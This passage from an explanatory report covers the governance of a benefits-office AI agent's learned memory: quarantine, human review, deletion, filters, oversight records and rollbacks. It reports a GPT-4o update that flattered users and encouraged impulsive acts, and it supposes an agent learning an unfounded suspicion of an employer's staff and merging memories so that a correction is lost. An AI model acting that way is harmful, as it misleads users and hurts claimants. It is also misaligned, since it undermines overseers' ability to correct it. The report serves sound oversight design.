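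| Scheduled re-test | Staff repeat the comparison every month and after every change of model | Office's technical staff |
| Correction | Mr Brandt's payslip turns out to be genuine, so the supervisor suspends the lesson, changes "three" to "two" and reopens the affected claims | Supervisor |
| Deletion | Mr Brandt asks the office to erase the note about him, and the software deletes it with everything derived from it | Office gives the order, provider's software carries it out |
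| Proof of deletion | The provider lists what the software deleted and when, and the office checks that the agent no longer discloses it | Provider and office |

Review takes the most judgement. If one payslip in 1,000 is normally forged, three forgeries among one employer's 400 payslips would happen by chance only about 0.8% of the time. But an office that deals with 200 employers of that size should expect one or two such clusters by chance. The reviewer could reasonably reject a lesson drawn from such a cluster, and should at least give it an expiry date if they accept it.

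Quarantine works only if an unapproved memory cannot influence the agent's behaviour. Jayaram and colleagues argue for this restriction, though they list approval rules as future work for their own software. The office should also have unapproved memories expire after, say, two weeks. Otherwise a growing backlog will push reviewers to approve memories they haven't read.

The proof of deletion should identify the deleted items by number, without repeating their text. It should also cover search indexes and backups, and name the person who ordered the deletion. The provider has to state separately whether any training run used the deleted items.

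### Keeping memory management away from the agent

In altk-evolve, the open-source memory software that Jayaram and colleagues built at IBM, the agent has no tools for looking through the memory store or merging new lessons with old ones. People do both through a web page, a command line or other software, so that curating the memory is "a governed, human-visible act".

Consolidation is risky because it can remove a correction without anyone deleting it. An agent might merge the old suspicion and the supervisor's correction into "payslips from employer X need extra care", which would look like a sensible compromise but omit the count of 400.

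The separation in altk-evolve is only partial. The agent can still create entries, share them with other agents and delete its own. When it saves the record of a finished task, the software extracts lessons automatically. An office that makes decisions about people should probably go further:

| Operation | In altk-evolve | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve memories | Agent | Agent, but approved memories only |
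| Save a task record or create an entry | Agent | Agent, into quarantine only |
| Share a memory with other agents | Agent | Supervisor |
| Delete a memory | Agent, for entries it owns | Supervisor |
| Consolidate and inspect | People | Supervisor and auditor |

People still need to check what the software does when they start it. To make lessons reusable, altk-evolve replaces specific names with general terms, so a named playlist becomes "a target playlist". This is useful for software tasks, but the same step could turn a suspicion about employer X into one about employers in general. A reviewer should therefore see the final wording next to the original.

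The drawback is that the agent can't tidy its own memory, so duplicates and outdated entries stay until a person deals with them. Jayaram and colleagues tested whether memory helps an agent complete tasks. They did not test whether this separation prevents bad memories, so the argument for it is based on reasoning.

### Rules that keep information out of memory

Reviewers will have less to read if the software rejects some kinds of memory before they reach quarantine, as Xu and colleagues' filter FENCE does. The assistant can still use the protected information in the current conversation, so the benefits agent could use a suspected forgery while preparing one claim without remembering it for the next.

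Filtering information beforehand also avoids relying on people to remove it later. When the 15 participants in the FENCE study used an ordinary assistant without the filter, only three found the page for managing memories, and seven asked the assistant to forget.

FENCE's users choose rules to protect themselves, whereas an office has to protect claimants who never see the settings. It might forbid:

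- general claims about the people connected with an employer, nationality or neighbourhood
- suspicions about a named person that no caseworker has confirmed
- instructions that come from documents sent in by outsiders

Under these rules, the software would have rejected the original lesson about employer X. The office could still let a person enter the reviewed count as an exception.

Software will apply such rules imperfectly. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 messages that three researchers had sorted into the 15 categories. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% of the matches, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. A smaller model that can run on an office's own computers found 82%. On decisions the researchers disagreed on, the best model's balanced accuracy fell from 97% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%.

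An office's rules would have unclear cases too. "Check payslips from employer X twice" is an instruction, not a claim about X, but it still implies that X is suspect. The filter should block unclear drafts, because wrongly blocking one loses the office a single lesson, while wrongly letting one through could affect many claimants. Staff should read a sample of what it blocks, and everything it lets through should still go to quarantine.

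FENCE excludes a whole conversation when one message matches. One participant objected that a long chat can contain months of unrelated material. The office could avoid this by applying its rules to each draft memory separately.

### Records that show oversight was possible

If the woman with the housing claim appeals, the office may have to show that somebody could have stopped the hold in May. An ordinary log may not show this. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle such a yes-or-no question only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses and contains the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time.

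Suppose the log for 12 May shows that the agent recommended a hold on a claim at 14:02 and the software applied it at 14:03. A supervisor with the power to release the claim may have been on duty and had until the next morning to do so before the letter went out. Or the supervisor may have been on leave with nobody covering, and the software may have sent the letter at once. The log would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of it can establish whether a supervisor could have released the claim in time, and adding more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

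Applied to the office, Janssen's criterion gives a fairly practical list:

| Question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Could a person have stopped the hold? | That the hold was a decision about a claimant, who had authority to release it, when they could first see it, and when it took effect |
| Had the office approved the lesson when the agent used it? | The times of approval, expiry and any withdrawal, the claims the approval covered, and the claims where the lesson was in the prompt |
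| Did Mr Brandt's note affect someone else's claim? | That the note was personal data, and the lineage from the note to the memories in that claim's prompt |

For the third question, the office also needs replays, because lineage shows only that the note's content could have reached the claim.

Janssen claims only that these features are necessary. A well-organised record can still be incomplete or false. Janssen plans an experiment in which expert panels answer such questions from plain logs, from logs with provenance links, and from records with both links and legal categories, but has no results yet. The paper also excludes questions about patterns, such as whether the agent treats X's staff fairly. The office has to answer those by testing many claims.

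Even a complete record doesn't show that the supervisor would have noticed the mistake. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received training". This is cheap, but an office could pass even if its overseers catch no mistakes. The auditor can instead watch overseers at work for a set time and count how many wrong outputs they detect and correctly override. This tests whether oversight works, but it takes expertise that small organisations often lack, and the results may not apply to another office.

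Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with tests of people, for example by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could be judged compliant after the fact. The office should therefore write down its pass mark before the test. They don't specify how often to repeat the test, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible triggers.

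### What Spain's supervisor recommends

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which it plans to revise to reflect the 2026 amendments. One of the guide's two worked examples is a system that proposes financial aid for families, which is very similar to the benefits agent.

For that system, AESIA recommends that an official check every proposed amount before it takes effect. It advises against relying on later correction in high-risk uses, because the harm may be hard to reverse. The system should log both its proposal and the official's decision. Officials should be able to see how accurate its predictions are and whether similar families get similar results.

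The organisation should also tell families why the system turned them down and what would have changed the result. An accurate explanation to the woman with the housing claim might be that the agent would have recommended approval if she had worked elsewhere. That would immediately expose what the agent had learned about employer X.

AESIA's most useful suggestion for testing overseers is a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct the error. The provider builds this mode for test environments only, so that no planted error reaches a real family. The benefits office could test its supervisor the same way, with the planted memories it uses to test an AI reviewer. It would need a fair number of cases, because a supervisor who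 catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents, of which the provider writes 20, the deployer writes 11, and the two share one. Most are requirements documents and manuals, so an organisation could complete the list without knowing whether its overseers catch mistakes. The guide also assumes that systems change in versions. In its other example, an insulin pump, staff pay special attention when a new release of the data or model arrives. This wouldn't cover an agent that writes new memories between releases.

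### What the deployer can't do alone

AESIA makes the provider responsible for the technical means of oversight. The deployer decides how much autonomy the system gets, runs acceptance tests and sets the daily procedure. For a learned lesson, the division could look like this:

| Task | Software firm (provider) | Benefits office (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and quarantine | Records the sources of every draft and keeps drafts out of the agent's searches | Decides what kinds of memory to allow |
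| Review and release | Supplies a review screen, a test copy and saved versions | Supplies reviewers, past claims and the pass mark |
| Correction and deletion | Supplies tools that reach derived memories, indexes and backups | Decides what is wrong, reopens claims and answers the claimant |
| Faults in the weights | Retrains the model or restores an earlier version, if necessary through the model's supplier | Reports the fault and stops using the system if necessary |

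The office can write rules and train reviewers by itself, but it can't recreate lineage that the software never recorded. It also can't build its own forced-error mode, delete copies on the firm's servers, or keep using a model that the supplier has switched off.

Before the office signs a contract, the firm should agree to give notice of changes to the model, its instructions and its settings, to keep earlier versions available for a stated period, and to restore one within a stated time. The contract should also specify whether the firm may train on the office's case notes, because they are difficult to remove from the weights later.

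### Withdrawing a learned change after release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the clearest documented withdrawal of this kind. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that the model was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

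OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Users had the old model back about five days after the release began. They presumably lost the improvements the update was meant to bring, including better use of memory and more recent data.

The update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. None of OpenAI's tests for approving releases measured sycophancy. The fault probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

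A benefits office shouldn't expect to notice a fault in three days. ChatGPT had a huge number of users who could see the flattery, while a claimant sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Restoring a model also leaves the notes it wrote in place, so staff should quarantine everything the agent stored while the faulty version was running.

A more recent case shows how a learned habit can persist after developers try to remove it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI eventually traced much of this to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered the training data.

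By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it learned the habit too. OpenAI suppressed the goblins in its coding tool with an instruction, which left the weights unchanged. This habit was harmless, but a suspicion about an employer could spread the same way, since developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. Anyone who withdraws a learned change should check which later models have already trained on text it influenced.

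Reviewers also need the power to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding the model protected users better than a fast rollback could have.

### Learning during use or in reviewed releases

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by freezing the system's learning between releases. The agent still takes notes on the claim it is handling, but when the claim is finished, the software discards or quarantines them. Test results then stay valid until the next release, and staff know when to test again and which version to restore.

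A system can still benefit from its memory after that memory is frozen. Jayaram and colleagues had an agent learn guidelines from one set of tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and then tested it on a separate set. The agent did its learning before the test, as it would with reviewed releases. It completed 73.2% of the tasks with the guidelines and 69.6% without them. The share of scenarios in which it completed every task rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, though the test was small and this was a rise from 28 to 36 of 56 scenarios. The experiment doesn't show how much more the agent would have gained by learning during the test.

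The main drawback of freezing is delay. Suppose an employer changes the layout of its payslips and the agent misreads five claims a day. If the office releases new lessons every 20 working days, the fix takes 10 working days on average to arrive, and caseworkers have to repair about 50 claims by hand. A person could shorten the delay by writing and approving a note about the new layout instead of waiting for the agent to learn it.

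Releases that bundle many changes can also hide how the changes interact, as the GPT-4o update did. Small releases are easier to trace if they don't overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding tool worse: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. None was a learned change. Because they affected different users at different times, they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce it at first. Reversing or fixing them took 34, 15 and 4 days, respectively. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to the tool's standing instructions, and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

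Frozen weights don't guarantee stable behaviour. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But in August 2025, an update to the software that runs the model made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours. A frozen release should keep the instructions, settings and approved memory unchanged as well as the weights, and the provider should log any change to the software that runs the model.

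| Arrangement | Main cost | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Learning takes effect during use | Mistakes reach live cases before anyone reviews them, and later memories build on them | A user's own preferences, or routine tasks where the user sees a mistake and can undo it |
| The agent proposes lessons, and people release them | Reviewers' time, and a delay before useful lessons take effect | Benefits, credit and hiring, where similar cases keep coming and mistakes harm other people |
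| No learning from use | Known mistakes recur until someone changes the system | Rare or very serious decisions, or organisations that can't staff a review |

Learning during use can also make sense where conditions change faster than people can review, as in detecting new kinds of fraud. What the system learns should then expire quickly and be used only to refer cases to a person.

The second arrangement suits the benefits office best. New lessons can wait for the next monthly release, but the supervisor must be able to suspend an existing lesson the same day.
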